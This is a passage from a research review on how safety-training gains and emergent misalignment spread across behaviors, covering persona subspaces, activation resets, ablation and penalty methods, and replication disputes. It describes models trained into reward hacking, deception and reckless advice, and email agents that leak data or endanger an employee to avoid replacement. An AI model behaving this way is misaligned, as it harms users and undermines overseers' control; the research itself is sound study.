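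$$\text{mediated share} = \frac{r_{\text{reset}} - r_{\text{trained}}}{r_{\text{untrained}} - r_{\text{trained}}},$$

where each $r$ is a rate of misbehavior on the same category and "untrained" means before safety training. A share of 0 means that the reset changed nothing, and a share of 1 means that it undid the whole gain.

The table gives an invented example. The developer trained the model on deception and withheld unauthorized access from training, then reset an honesty direction and, as a control, a matched random direction.

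| Category (all figures invented) | Untrained | Trained | After reset | After random reset | Mediated share | Share for random reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (trained) | 50% | 10% | 26% | 12% | 40% | 5% |
| Unauthorized access (withheld) | 40% | 16% | 34% | 18% | 75% | 8% |

For unauthorized access, the reset brings back 18 of the 24 points that training removed, and the random reset brings back 2. The share is lower for deception, which is consistent with a shared disposition. Training on deception also taught the model habits that help only in conversations like those it practiced on, and the reset leaves those habits in place. They are little use when the model comes across a password, so more of the gain on unauthorized access has to depend on something general. A high share on deception and almost none on unauthorized access would mean that the honesty direction matters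 for what the model learned but does not explain the transfer.

Measuring a share precisely takes a lot of data. If each rate in the second row came from a separate set of 100 tests, the 95% interval around 75% would run from about 25% to 125%. With 1,000 tests per rate, it would run from about 59% to 91%. The share also becomes meaningless when the gain might be zero. Nadaf reports a ratio only when the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero, which is a good rule here too.

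Shares for different representations don't have to add up to 100%. If the model behaves well only when honesty and caution are both high, resetting either one could undo the entire gain, in which case each would have a share of 100%.

Safety training barely moves the activations along a random direction, so resetting that direction as a control changes them much less than resetting the honesty direction does. A fairer control shifts the activations in a random direction by the same amount as resetting the honesty direction does.

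Even then, beating a random direction is an easy test to pass. *SteerCheck* (2026) compared one steering direction with 960 others, scaled so that each changed the model's output probabilities by the same amount. Directions almost perpendicular to the original had 26.5% of its effect on average, and those at a cosine of 0.30 to it had about 70%. An honesty direction could therefore have a large mediated share just because it partly overlaps with the direction responsible for the gains. The developer can check this by resetting directions for rival explanations, such as caution, in the same way.

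### A persona subspace and the spread of bad advice

The most thorough two-sided test is Nadaf's, from July 2026, which studies bad behavior that spreads. Nadaf extracted the subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model, before any harmful training. The model first answered a question under a neutral prompt. It then read its answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a dangerously reckless writer and once after a prompt describing a carefully cautious one. Because the answer had the same wording both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer rather than the content of the answer.

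Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four topics (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four main directions per topic. The subspaces spanned by these directions had an average overlap of 0.513 between two topics, by the measure described earlier, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces.

That ratio of 657 is weaker evidence than it seems, because random subspaces are again too low a baseline. Nadaf built subspaces in the same way for writing style, such as formal or casual, and for subject framing. The style subspaces overlapped across topics by 0.801 and the subject subspaces by 0.455.

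A more useful question is whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace. Nadaf merged the four topics into an eight-dimensional persona core, did the same for style, and measured how much of the persona core lay inside the style core. The overlap was 18%, below the 30% limit Nadaf had set in advance. Chance would give 0.16%, so persona and style are related, but most of the persona core lies outside the style core.

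Nadaf then used the subspace at three middle layers for the interventions in this table. The training data was risky financial advice, and the rates are for misaligned answers outside finance.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Without the intervention | With a random subspace or direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout harmful training | 0.0% | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Remove it only after harmful training | 17.7% | 27.9% | 28.2% |
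| Add its main direction to the original model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Remove it from the weight updates during training | 26.6% | 26.7% | not run |

Removing the subspace during training reduced the rate of misalignment to 0.0%. Nadaf switched the intervention off before testing, so this result reflects how training had changed the weights. The intervention also worked when the training lasted twice as long (0.024%, against 25.3% without it) and when the data was about extreme sports instead of finance. The subspace overlaps with Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis (cosine 0.565), so the intervention might merely have disturbed the assistant character. Nadaf removed the overlapping part from the subspace and repeated the experiment, and the rate was still 0.0%.

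The random control, at 27.5%, is a weaker comparison than it appears. The random subspace matched the persona subspace in dimensions and layers, but the persona subspace accounts for a much larger share of the model's activations. The comparison therefore can't show whether the effect is specific to the persona subspace or would occur with any heavily used subspace. Nadaf points this out but did not run a control matched on share of activations.

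Removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (interval 17% to 52%). This figure is the closest to a mediated share, because it concerns a finished model. Removing the subspace during training eliminated all of the misalignment. The difference could mean that the trained model has other routes to misaligned answers, or that removal at three layers is a weaker intervention once the weights have adapted to using the subspace. It isn't possible to tell which from Nadaf's data. Either way, a developer who repeats safety training with an honesty subspace removed will learn whether the gain can form without that subspace, but may greatly overestimate how much of the existing gain depends on it.

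### How much an injection proves

To test sufficiency, Nadaf added the subspace's main direction to the original model's activations at increasing strengths. The share of misaligned answers was zero at 10% of the typical activation length, 5.6% at 20%, and 45.4% at 30%, which was higher than after the harmful training itself. A random direction produced no misaligned answers at any of these strengths. At 50%, fewer than one answer in 20 was coherent.

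Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a much smaller effect. They took a direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They used a different direction and a different scale of model, so the two results do not contradict each other, but a direction described as "sufficient" can have a large or small effect.

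An injection can also succeed by pushing the model's activations into states that don't occur naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examined steering vectors that were much longer than the natural changes in the models' activations. In a Llama model, a vector for a target task had a normalized effect of 0.82. The direction in which the activations naturally move for that task, scaled to the same length, had an effect of −0.10, and steering at natural strength did almost nothing. To test a safety gain, the developer should therefore move the original model's honesty component only as far as training moved it. If reward hacking falls at that strength, the change in honesty is enough to explain at least part of the gain. If it falls only after a push ten times as long, the experiment shows a way to steer the model but gives little evidence about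 what training did.

### Why the same edit fails in the weights

Removing the subspace from the weight updates had no effect (last row of the table), even though removing it from the activations was decisive. Another run kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace, and the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. The weight changes therefore have some effect through the subspace, but most of the change that matters lies outside it.

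Nadaf also tried three weight edits to repair finished models. One was meant to separate the general tendency to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad character, but it reduced that ability at least as much as the tendency. Another subtracted the persona part of the weight change, which made up 0.3% of the total change, and did not reduce misalignment in any of the three models.

The last edit removed the subspace from the matrices that write into the activations. To test whether this had removed the tendency or only hidden it, Nadaf injected the persona direction again. Misalignment returned as strongly as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the re-extracted subspace lay inside the space that the edit had supposedly cleared. These results are based on the probabilities of prepared answers rather than on freely written ones, and all three edits used the same simple method of translating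 activation directions into weights. Still, they show that a developer cannot assume that an activation direction marks where in the weights a safety gain is stored.

### What the study says about accumulation

Nadaf designed the study partly to test the accumulation account, which holds that training alters directions that happen to serve several behaviors. Some of the evidence instead favors a shared representation of the text's author. The subspace existed before the harmful training, and blocking it prevented misalignment from spreading. A fixed amount of bad data spread across four topics also raised the probability of misaligned answers more than equally varied harmless data did.

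However, harmless data accounts for much of the movement. Nadaf measured how strongly the first training step pushes the model toward misaligned answers, and found that ordinary chat data pushed it harder than insecure code did. The effect of bad intent appeared only when Nadaf compared the same code with and without an educational purpose. Both versions shared a large push, and bad intent added about 7% to it. Nadaf does not know what causes the shared push.

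The study uses one model of one size, trained by updating a small add-on to its weights. In the original experiments on GPT-4o, training on insecure code caused misalignment, and giving the same code an educational purpose prevented it. The study's model did not reproduce this standard result. It gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose.

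Evidence for a single shared subspace is also mixed in other models. Nadaf found that three models trained on different bad advice had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a sharing index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from four kinds of bad data in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After they corrected for dimensions along which all activations vary, the cosine was 0.27 for code and medicine and at most 0.12 for every other pair. The cosine for finance and sports fell from 0.57 before the correction to 0.04 after it. Two categories can therefore appear to share a representation under one measure but not another, which is another reason to prefer interventions.

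### Blocking a representation during training

Several groups have blocked directions during training to prevent bad behavior from spreading. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the closest to Nadaf's method. It removes chosen directions from the activations during training and leaves the model unmodified for testing. It differs from Nadaf's method mainly in finding the directions by comparing the original model with one that training has already misaligned. According to Drake and Eberstadt, concept ablation fine-tuning reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a Qwen coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model.

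Drake and Eberstadt did the same with a single persona direction. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still learned to write insecure code at nearly the same rate (8.0% against 10.4%). They ran this only once, but it is evidence that the spread of misalignment can shrink while the trained behavior stays.

They also found a case where a similar intervention backfired. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, which made 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When they steered the model away from the persona throughout training, the rate rose to 49.7%. It rose by at least 23 percentage points in each of three training runs, while with steering along random directions the rate stayed at or below its normal level.

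Their explanation is that training compensated for the steering. Suppose the bad answers are easiest to produce with a persona component of 5, and the researcher subtracts 3 at every step. Training can change the weights so that they produce 8, and once the steering stops, the component is higher than ordinary training would have made it. Ablation sets the component to zero whatever the weights produce, so training can't compensate by making it larger. The same explanation fits the work on persona vectors, in which Chen and colleagues *added* an unwanted trait's vector during training and so reduced the pressure on the weights to acquire the trait.

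A developer could make the same mistake with a safety gain. If steering away from honesty during safety training produced a more honest model, the developer might wrongly conclude that honesty had nothing to do with the gain.

### Penalties and backup routes

Instead of removing a feature, researchers can make it costly for training to strengthen it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu do this in *BLOCK-EM*. They first selected 20 SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause misalignment in the original model and repair it in a misaligned one, much as OpenAI had found the toxic persona feature. For features that rise with misalignment, they then trained with the loss

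$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\left(0,\; c_k^{\text{now}} - c_k^{\text{before}}\right)^2,$$

averaged over tokens, where $c_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the toy model's deception feature was at 5 before training and is now at 7, the penalty is 4λ. If it is at 4, there is no penalty, because the loss only discourages movement in the bad direction. Features that fall with misalignment get the mirror image.

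Ordinary training on bad financial advice made 40% of the model's answers to general test questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, though 12% of the answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu also froze the layers after the penalized one, misalignment fell to about 3% without the added incoherence. Penalizing the same 20 features from the financial model also reduced misalignment from training on other kinds of bad advice. Across six topics, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% and the trained behavior by only 4%. Penalizing random features did not have this effect, and penalizing the features that had changed the most worked less well than penalizing those that passed the steering tests.

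With more passes over the data, however, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations: the features might have changed meaning, later layers might have learned to work around the penalty, or the model might have come to use other directions at the same layer or earlier. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which is some evidence against a change in meaning. Misalignment also returned when they froze the later layers, so it can return without changes to those layers.

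They then replaced the misaligned model's entire activation at the penalized layer with the original model's as it wrote each token. The misalignment disappeared, with no increase in refusals or incoherent answers. The misalignment therefore still depended on that layer, but no longer mainly on the 20 features. They searched again and found other features there that could steer misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower for longer.

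A low mediated share is hard to interpret because the safety gain may run through a shared disposition that the model represents in several directions, only one of which the developer has found. To check for this, the developer can compare the subspace reset with a full reset of the same layer. If the full reset undoes the whole gain and the subspace reset undoes a fifth of it, most of the gain passes through directions at that layer that the developer hasn't identified. If both undo a fifth, the developer should look at other layers.

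Good behavior, too, can arise through several mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Steering along each produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which suggested a single mechanism. Ablation revealed that several components remained, which a sufficiency test alone would have missed.

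### Damage that looks like an answer

Before running the experiment, Nadaf required a model trained with the subspace removed to show the trained behavior, reckless financial advice, at a rate within 5 points of ordinary training. It fell far short, never giving such advice, while the ordinarily trained model gave it 90.2% of the time. The model with the subspace removed was more coherent than before, so the intervention hadn't simply broken it. But it may have lost the ability to take on a bad character at all, in which case the absence of misalignment elsewhere is weak evidence about how bad behavior spreads.

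Nadaf can't rule out that the intervention made all answers more benign. The same judge scored both the financial advice and the other answers for alignment, so a general shift would have lowered both misalignment rates. A model trained on harmless data kept its behavior under the same intervention, but its behavior was already benign, so this result doesn't rule out a general shift either. Nadaf didn't test whether the model could still write a convincing villain when asked.

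A developer who removes an honesty subspace during safety training faces the same difficulty. If the model then fails to improve on reward hacking, the developer first needs to check whether it still improved on deception and sycophancy. If it didn't, the intervention may have kept the training from working, leaving no improvement to transfer to reward hacking.

Resets carry the opposite risk. A reset may make the model worse at programming, so that it fails more tasks and reward hacks more often for reasons unrelated to honesty. The developer should therefore also test the reset model on ordinary coding tasks, general knowledge and harmless chats. Stronger interventions may do more damage. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% by ablating a persona direction at a few layers, with no loss of coherence. Ablating it at every layer reduced misalignment to 3.1% but also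 made the model somewhat less coherent, so it is unclear how much of the further drop came from removing the persona.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured this kind of damage in more detail. They identified and removed the part of a steering vector that makes a model easier to attack, while limiting both false refusals and changes to the intended effect. Scores on knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following tests mostly stayed within a few points of those for the original vectors. In one experiment, dropping both limits reduced attack success slightly further, so that version would look better on attack results alone, but it also raised false refusals by 50 points.

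### The nearest tests of good behavior

No published study appears to have measured what share of a safety gain on a withheld category is mediated by a representation. Li and Kasneci's result on sycophancy, mentioned earlier, comes from the right kind of test, but it concerns a sycophancy steering vector's effect on attack success. Removing the average harmful component of three other steering vectors undid a little over half of that effect. Removing a component fitted to the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success from 10.6 points above the level without steering to 5.5 points below it.

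The components for the three other behaviors had cosines between 0.24 and 0.84, which also suggests partial sharing. But the experiment concerns a side effect of steering rather than an improvement from training, and this comparison did not include a random direction. The fitted component also illustrates a problem with shares, because it undid about 150% of the harm and so must have made the model safer in some way unrelated to reversing the steering.

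*Alignment is Localized* (2025) comes closer to the training question. It copied activations from a model trained on human preferences into its base model, which consistently increased a log-probability measure of the preferred behavior. The controls used random activations and activations copied from a model into itself. Copying a model's own activations should change nothing, so this control catches errors in the procedure. The study also varied how much of the trained activation to mix in, from none to all. A developer could reset the honesty component gradually in the same way, since a gain that fades steadily as the component returns to its old value is more convincing than a single comparison. But the study did not withhold a category of misbehavior, so it provides evidence about how preference training works, not why its benefits spread.

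The other relevant result is a correlation in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, which tracked one model as training brought its grouping of moral actions closer to human judgments. As the match improved, the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 24.2% to a low of 15.1%. Late in training, the match slipped from 0.241 to 0.196, and the share rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. Because both trends reversed together, it is less likely that they were correlated only because both changed steadily during training. Something else, such as a general tendency to refuse, could still have driven both. Resetting only the grouping in the best checkpoint to its earlier state would show whether the harmful answers come back.

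## Ruling out surface overlap between training and test

If a developer resets an honesty direction and most of the improvement on reward hacking disappears, the direction still may not represent honesty. The training conversations and the coding tasks might both end with the assistant reporting on its own work, and the direction might track that kind of report instead. The improvement would then come from this resemblance and might not extend to misbehavior that looks different. To rule this out, the developer has to measure how similar the training and test material are, then vary that similarity.

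### Measuring overlap before training

The measurements should come from the model before safety training, because training can itself make the activations for two prompts more alike. At a middle layer, the developer records the activation $h(x)$ at the last token of each prompt, averages it over the $n$ training prompts, and computes how far each test prompt lies from that center:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h(x_j), \qquad D(x) = 1 - \frac{h(x)\cdot\mu}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

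If the toy model's training prompts are centered at (3, 4, 0), a test prompt at (1, 2, 2) is at a cosine distance of 1 − 11/15 = 0.27 from the center, and one at (2, −1, 2) is at 1 − 2/15 = 0.87. The developer in the opening example should compute separate centers for deception and sycophancy, because the average of two clusters can be far from both.

Cosine distance is safer than straight-line distance. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the two in Google's Gemma 3 and found that straight-line distance from a set of insecure code mostly measured the length of the activations, and that its correlation with later misbehavior had the opposite sign.

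Activation distance can reflect wording, format or meaning, so the developer also needs measures that use only the text. A simple measure of shared wording is the fraction of a test prompt's words and short phrases that also occur in the training data. To compare format, the developer can record each prompt's length, whether it contains code, whether it asks for advice, and how much freedom it leaves the model. Li and colleagues had a language model rate that freedom. The more open-ended test prompts were also closer to the training data in three datasets of bad advice, but not in insecure code. Distance in those three datasets therefore partly measures how much room a prompt leaves for a bad answer.

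A center is a crude summary of a dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, instead took the main directions along which the training prompts vary and measured how much of each test prompt lies within them:

$$f(x) = \frac{\lVert V^{\top}(h(x)-\mu)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)-\mu\rVert},$$

where the columns of $V$ are those directions. They then trained two Qwen models on bad data and checked whether the activations for each test prompt moved the way those for the training prompts did. With 128 directions at layer 32, the overlap before training explained 84% of the variation in how similar the movements were, against 3% for random directions. At the last layer it explained only 26%. These figures concern movement inside the model, which need not produce misbehavior.

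Another measure compares the gradients of examples, which describe how learning from each one would change the weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used gradient similarity to connect broadly harmful answers to the insecure code that had caused them. But the method requires examples of the later behavior, and gradients for one model's answers did not always carry over to another's.

### Crossing format with category

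In the opening example, the reward-hacking tasks differ from the training conversations in both category and format. The developer can separate the two by writing tests for every combination. Deception in a coding task could mean reporting that tests passed when the model never ran them. For reward hacking in a chat, the user could mention that a program will grade an essay by counting keywords, which lets the model stuff the essay with them. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of gains over the baseline:

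| Explanation | Deception, chat (as in training) | Deception, coding | Reward hacking, chat | Reward hacking, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap in format | Large | Little or none | Large | Little or none |
| A lesson about deception only | Large | Large | Little or none | Little or none |
| Shared disposition | Large | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| Shared disposition active only in chats | Large | Little or none | Clear | Little or none |

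The fall from 40 cheating programs to 25 belongs in the last column. Overlap can explain it only if some training chats resembled coding tasks, perhaps because they involved code. The developer could remove those chats, retrain, and see how much of the gain is left.

It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a gain comes from overlap in format or from a disposition that is active only in chats. Resetting activations along the honesty direction to their values before training can help. If honesty is involved, the reset should undo much of the gain on reward hacking in chats, and shifting activations toward honesty in a coding task should reduce cheating there too. If the model has only learned a style of answering chats, neither intervention should have much effect.

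It also helps to vary the format of the training data, by training one copy of the model on the chats and another on the same situations rewritten as coding tasks. The two versions have to match in every other respect, including easily overlooked ones such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one open model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the misaligned model, and more risky advice then failed to misalign it again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched their lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again, so what had looked like good behavior spreading was largely an effect of answer length.

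Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how misbehavior spreads across subjects and tasks. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), misaligned a separate model on each of the 12 combinations, and tested every model on all of them. Misbehavior usually spread most to prompts with the same task, and changing the subject mattered less. It also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do.

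They repeated this with a small network they had trained from scratch on meaningless symbols. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, and they arbitrarily called one misaligned. After they retrained the network to give misaligned answers on one task in one domain, these answers became 84 to 93 percentage points more common on the same task in all five domains, including one almost unrelated to the training domain. On the other tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points and was largest for tasks that select symbols in a similar way to the trained task.

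This network had never seen a human character, so behavior can spread widely and in a structured way without a persona. Pushing the original network along a single direction, at five times the natural strength, cut its "aligned" answers from 96% to 23%. A direction that steers behavior across several tasks is therefore weak evidence for a disposition when the tasks may share a computation.

Repair was less selective. When Askin and colleagues retrained the misaligned language models on good answers, misbehavior fell close to zero in most of the 12 combinations, whatever the original bad data had been. This is hard to explain by similarity of task or subject. But these models had already gone through extensive safety training, so a few good answers may have revived what they had learned. A model with a new safety gain may not have had such training.

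### How well distance predicts misbehavior

Li and colleagues make the most direct case that similarity to the training data explains how bad behavior spreads. They trained six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. For testing, they took 822 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and kept only those that a model with an evil system prompt had answered harmfully. A language model then rated the trained models' answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (evil).

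Requests that were closer to the training data before training tended to get worse answers afterward. The rank correlation between distance and rating averaged −0.73 over the 12 settings. For the original models it was −0.07, so closeness to the training data had little relation to answer quality before training. The correlation is probably weaker for individual requests, because the team averaged the ratings in groups of up to 20. They also reported the best layer for each setting, although the pattern appeared at many layers.

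They next changed the format of the training data but kept its content. Bad advice about donating blood became a function that returns the wrong decision about who may donate, and insecure code became a conversation in which the assistant recommends the insecure solution. Training on the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average on the usual test questions, which are in chat format. So format matters a great deal, but nearly half of the effect remained. Some of that may itself come from overlap, because the functions in some of the rewritten examples return the original sentence.

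The team also questioned the convergent misalignment direction that Soligo and colleagues described in 2025. They extracted a direction from each misaligned model and compared them in pairs. Four of these comparisons, averaged over all layers, form their own small crossed design. "Odd tastes" is a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular but harmless preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

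| Training sets compared | Format | Content | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and odd tastes, both as chat (Qwen) | Same | Different | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice, both as chat (Olmo) | Same | Different | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice, as chat and as code (Qwen) | Different | Same | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice as chat, odd tastes as code (Qwen) | Different | Different | −0.12 |

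In this comparison, the directions were more similar when they shared a format than when they shared content. Dangerous medical advice and harmless musical tastes produced nearly the same direction, which suggests that part of the direction has little to do with harm. But a similarity of 0.46 is far above chance, so something about the content carried over from chat to code.

Finally, they tested whether ablating a direction found in one model would reduce misalignment in another. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction at one layer reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. An honesty direction found in one safety-trained model therefore may not have the same role in another.

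### What activation distance leaves open

The correlation of −0.73 would count against a shared disposition if distance measured only surface features. Li and colleagues have evidence that it does not. They made hundreds of versions of the eight standard test questions by paraphrasing them or appending random tokens. Random tokens alone could change the average rating of a question's answers by more than 50 points, but distance hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.07. Since distance was predictive only when the requests differed in meaning, it probably tracks meaning more than wording.

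The main result is therefore compatible with a shared disposition. A request for advice about a risky investment is close to bad medical advice partly because both give the assistant a chance to be careless with someone's welfare. A careless disposition would also show most clearly on such requests. To distinguish surface overlap from a shared disposition, a developer would need pairs of prompts that offer the same opportunity to misbehave but differ in their distance from the training data, or the reverse.

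The large effect of random tokens also shows that surface details matter in ways that distance doesn't capture. A direction fitted to predict the ratings did better on these altered questions, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But the team fitted it to the trained models' answers on other requests, so it couldn't be used to make a forecast before training.

To test the persona explanation, the team compared the trained models with models they had told to be evil. Distance predicted how badly the trained models behaved (an average correlation of −0.75 on an unfiltered set of requests) but not how badly the prompted ones did (−0.08). They concluded that emergent misalignment isn't a general evil persona. But the prompted models' average is misleading because it combines values from −0.66 to 0.69. In Olmo, the correlation was about the same for the prompted model (−0.66) as for the trained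 one (−0.65). An evil system prompt also applies to every request, whereas training could strengthen a persona mainly in situations like the ones it covered.

The borrowed direction's failure has other possible explanations. Suppose one model's misbehavior runs along (0.71, 0.71, 0) in the toy space and another's along (0.71, −0.71, 0). Their cosine similarity is zero, so removing one leaves the other intact, but resetting the whole plane of the first two coordinates would affect both models. Two categories can therefore share a subspace even if no single direction carries over, and the developer should test the subspace before rejecting a common cause. The Olmo experiment also didn't include a random direction for comparison, so some of the rise to 15.28% could be a side effect of disturbing the model.

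All of these results come from supervised training on harmful answers. The spread of training effects may depend on distance differently under reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for its trait training. Nobody appears to have tested whether distance predicts where a safety gain spreads. Running this test on Jagadeesh and colleagues' 53 evaluations would take little extra work, since it needs only the starting model's activations and the gains they have already measured. Nadaf found that most of a persona subspace lies outside a style subspace, which is some reason to expect that distance won't explain everything, though this finding also comes from studying bad behavior.

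### When the same data teaches different things

Overlap between training answers and test questions can't be the whole explanation if two models trained on the same answers change in different ways. Betley and colleagues found this when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code. The model became broadly misaligned when the users in the training data hadn't asked for insecure code, but not in the educational control, where they had. The answers were the same in both cases, so their resemblance to the test questions can't account for the difference.

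The users' messages did differ, though, which matters. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1. The model trained on educational examples gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain test questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt presented the same questions as material for a class. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero. The stated purpose had therefore confined the misalignment to prompts that resembled the training data rather than preventing it. In GPT-4o the rate under the class prompt was only 0.3%, so the original control is more convincing for that model.

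The control also failed in Nadaf's Qwen model, where the educational purpose did not reduce misalignment. Many other open models show little or no broad misalignment after training on insecure code, so there is little or none for the control to reduce. The control is strong evidence about GPT-4o but weak evidence about language models in general.

The closest equivalent for good behavior is a method that Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Before teaching a model by example, they train it on synthetic documents that discuss its *model spec*, a description of how the model should behave and why. In a demonstration, they gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B different specs. The reason given for a set of cheese preferences was a concern for affordability in one spec and a liking for American things in the other. Both copies then learned the same preferences, such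 as cream cheese over Brie, from the same conversations.

The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second became more pro-American on political questions. Both copies were trained on the same conversations, so the conversations' similarity to the tests can't explain the difference. The documents' similarity to the tests could, because a document about affordability resembles a question about cheap transportation. But copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese preferences generalized less well. The cheese examples seem to have strengthened whichever value the documents had linked to them, as we would expect from the persona account if examples are evidence about character.

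The same method reduced more serious misbehavior. Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two Qwen models on short conversations, then tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent it. Training on both the documents and the conversations reduced misbehavior from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training without the documents, on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. The gain is large despite the big change in format, but it isn't a gain on a withheld category, because the documents discussed self-preservation and explained why fear of being shut down leads to bad judgment.

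Askin and colleagues separated training text from behavior in another way. They trained a student model to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities for each next token, on text that could come from a different model. A student trained by a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring misbehaved on 65.2% of medical tutoring prompts, and still did so on 61.5% when the text came from a model misaligned on sports summaries. With a teacher misaligned on sports summaries, the two kinds of text led to rates of 5.0% and 8.5%. So the teacher, not the text, determined where the misbehavior appeared, though the text affected how much the student picked up. In Llama, students misbehaved 71.5% of the time after learning from a teacher on varied everyday prompts and 31.8% after learning on math problems, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

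### Fixes that hold only in some contexts

Contextual cues can also determine whether a general disposition shows. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate was 25.0% when the system prompt included an instruction to answer in a template that looked like code.

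The cue can be a topic instead of a format. They also trained the model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but gave none when the user was bored on a road trip.

A model can learn such a boundary even if the training data contains no good behavior to contrast with the bad. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) trained models only on harmful medical advice and always asked for answers between a particular pair of tags. The models later gave misaligned answers 12.2% to 22.8% of the time when a question asked for the tags, and at most 1.0% of the time when it did not.

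A prompt's wording sometimes affects a model's behavior more than its meaning does. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 an unwanted persona under a system prompt that told it to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing, hoping this would keep the persona from appearing without the prompt. It mostly did, but the persona often returned under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters," which shares most of its words with the original.

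Training meant to repair a misaligned model can have the same weakness. After GPT-4o had learned to write insecure code, the team trained it on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Almost all of its answers to plain questions then looked aligned, but with the code-like template 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. These misaligned answers were few and came from only two of the eight questions, but they show that good behavior may spread less completely to the contexts in which the model learned to misbehave.

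The cue controls when the misbehavior appears, but the content of the misbehavior goes well beyond the training examples, so these results don't favor overlap over a shared disposition. The only bad examples in the recipe data were poisonous fish dishes, yet the model also gave misaligned answers about fishing trips. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models can learn conditional personas, acting like a different character whenever the cue is present. In the table of predictions, this would be a disposition active only in certain formats.

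The model may have become honest only on prompts that resemble the safety data. To test this, the developer can run the reward-hacking tasks once as they are and once with features of the training chats added, such as the same system prompt and conversational opening. If cheating falls only in the second version, the gain depends on those features. The developer should then compare where the activations lie along the honesty direction in the two versions, since a disposition that depends on the features should move the activations along that direction only when the features are present.

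### Disputes over replication

Much of this evidence rests on emergent misalignment, and researchers disagree about how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reproduced it in GPT-4o but found that training on insecure code consistently caused it in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. Larger models tended to show a bigger effect (r = 0.67), but this correlation comes from 13 models and may depend on the two or three largest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear link to size in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. But its largest model has 70 billion parameters, so its results don't show whether the effect becomes reliable above 200 billion.

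Training on bad medical advice caused misalignment in all 12 open models, partly because the training data overlapped with the test. The test questions were about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of reckless medical advice. On a test of truthfulness, training on medical advice and training on code did similar damage, affecting 58% and about 50% of models respectively. The choice of test can make one dataset look far more dangerous than another.

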